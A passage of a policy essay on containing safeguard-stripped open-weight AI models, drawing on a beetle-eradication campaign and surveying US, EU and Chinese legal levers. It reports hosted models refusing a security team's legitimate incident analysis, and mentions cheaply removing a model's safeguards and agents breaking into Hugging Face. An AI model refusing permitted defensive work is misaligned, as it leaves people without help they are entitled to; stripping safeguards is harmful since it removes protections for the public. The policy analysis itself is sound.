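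The campaign against the Asian longhorn beetle in Cornuda, in northern Italy, shows what stronger removal can involve. For the first four years, crews felled infested trees and a few close to them. The zone under restrictions still grew from 4,105 hectares to 7,594 (including a wide buffer around the infested trees). In late 2012 the region ordered crews to fell every susceptible tree within 50 metres of an infested one, and later widened this to 100 metres. Inspectors found no infested trees from 2016 onwards, and the authorities declared success in 2020. Marchioro and Faccoli can't show that the wider felling was responsible, since crews were also searching more than 36,000 trees twice a year, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

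### Costs to legitimate users

Crews felled 2,361 trees around Cornuda, 1,204 of which had no known infestation. Owners of private gardens could choose a free young replacement tree but received no money. Any attempt to contain AI models would also affect people who had done nothing wrong.

Closing an account on a model hub can remove many unrelated models along with the targeted ones. RichardErkhov, one of the three accounts that made 52% of the compressed copies, had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were compressed copies of stripped models. Hugging Face could remove just those 364, but someone would have to identify them first. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, have verified accounts on the site, according to Hugging Face (2026), so a slow review of every upload would delay many ordinary businesses.

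Even 10a Labs, which wants more attention to stripped models, classified only 25% of the applications that use them as explicitly malicious. It called the other 75% ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. (The company relied on one AI model for this classification and didn't have people check its accuracy.)

Restrictions can also hinder people responding to an attack. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to use AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercially hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive material inside the company. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models but having a vetted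 open-weight model ready for work the hosted models refuse.

A ban on stripped variants wouldn't have stopped the team from using GLM-5.2, which is an ordinary open-weight model, but a ban on all capable open-weight models would have. This is a good reason to limit particular dangerous models or accounts, exempt vetted defenders, and allow appeals. Exemptions have to take effect within hours, because a security team can't wait a month for permission during an attack.

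### Legal levers as of December 2026

A regulator can act before developers release a model, while hosts are running it, or after people have downloaded it. Most measures governments have adopted or proposed are strongest before release.

| Measure | Status | Main lever | Limit for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposal | Government evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
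| MONITOR Act (US) | Proposal | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Can't recall weights that are already public |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | Safety duties for the most powerful models, and orders to restrict or withdraw them | Lighter duties for most open models |
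| Export controls (China) | Draft | Licences for sending restricted AI technology abroad | Exempts technology that is already public |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three American proposals. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican supporter. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

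For open-weight models, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement comes closest to port quarantine against pests, because it applies before anyone can copy the model. Its success would depend on whether the regulator could recognise a dangerous model in advance. After release, the power to block a model would still be useful if the regulator could use it against American hosts, but it wouldn't affect copies already on people's laptops.

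The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make developers pay for more of the damage their models do to outsiders, which should encourage large companies to release models more carefully. It would do less to deter an anonymous person who strips a model's safeguards, because a victim would have to identify that person, who might be unable to pay.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, the developer could comply by deleting its own files and asking model hubs to do the same, but every private copy would remain.

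People who strip safeguards mostly fall outside these duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less. In one experiment cited in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, researchers removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Other laws may still apply to what people do with the modified model.

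On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

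The exemption is realistic, but the draft would do nothing about the Chinese models now in use abroad. Simplified licensing could still give Beijing some control over future open releases if officials sometimes refused licences. If they refused often, Chinese developers might keep their best models closed, which would reduce the supply of cheap models as well as dangerous ones.

No single government controls the supply of models that people strip. 10a Labs traced 57% of the stripped models and their copies to Western originals and 38% to Chinese ones. If only Western or only Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights, people could switch to the other group's models. Each government could still order hosts on its own territory to stop running a particular model. That would probably work fastest for the largest models, because they need data centres.
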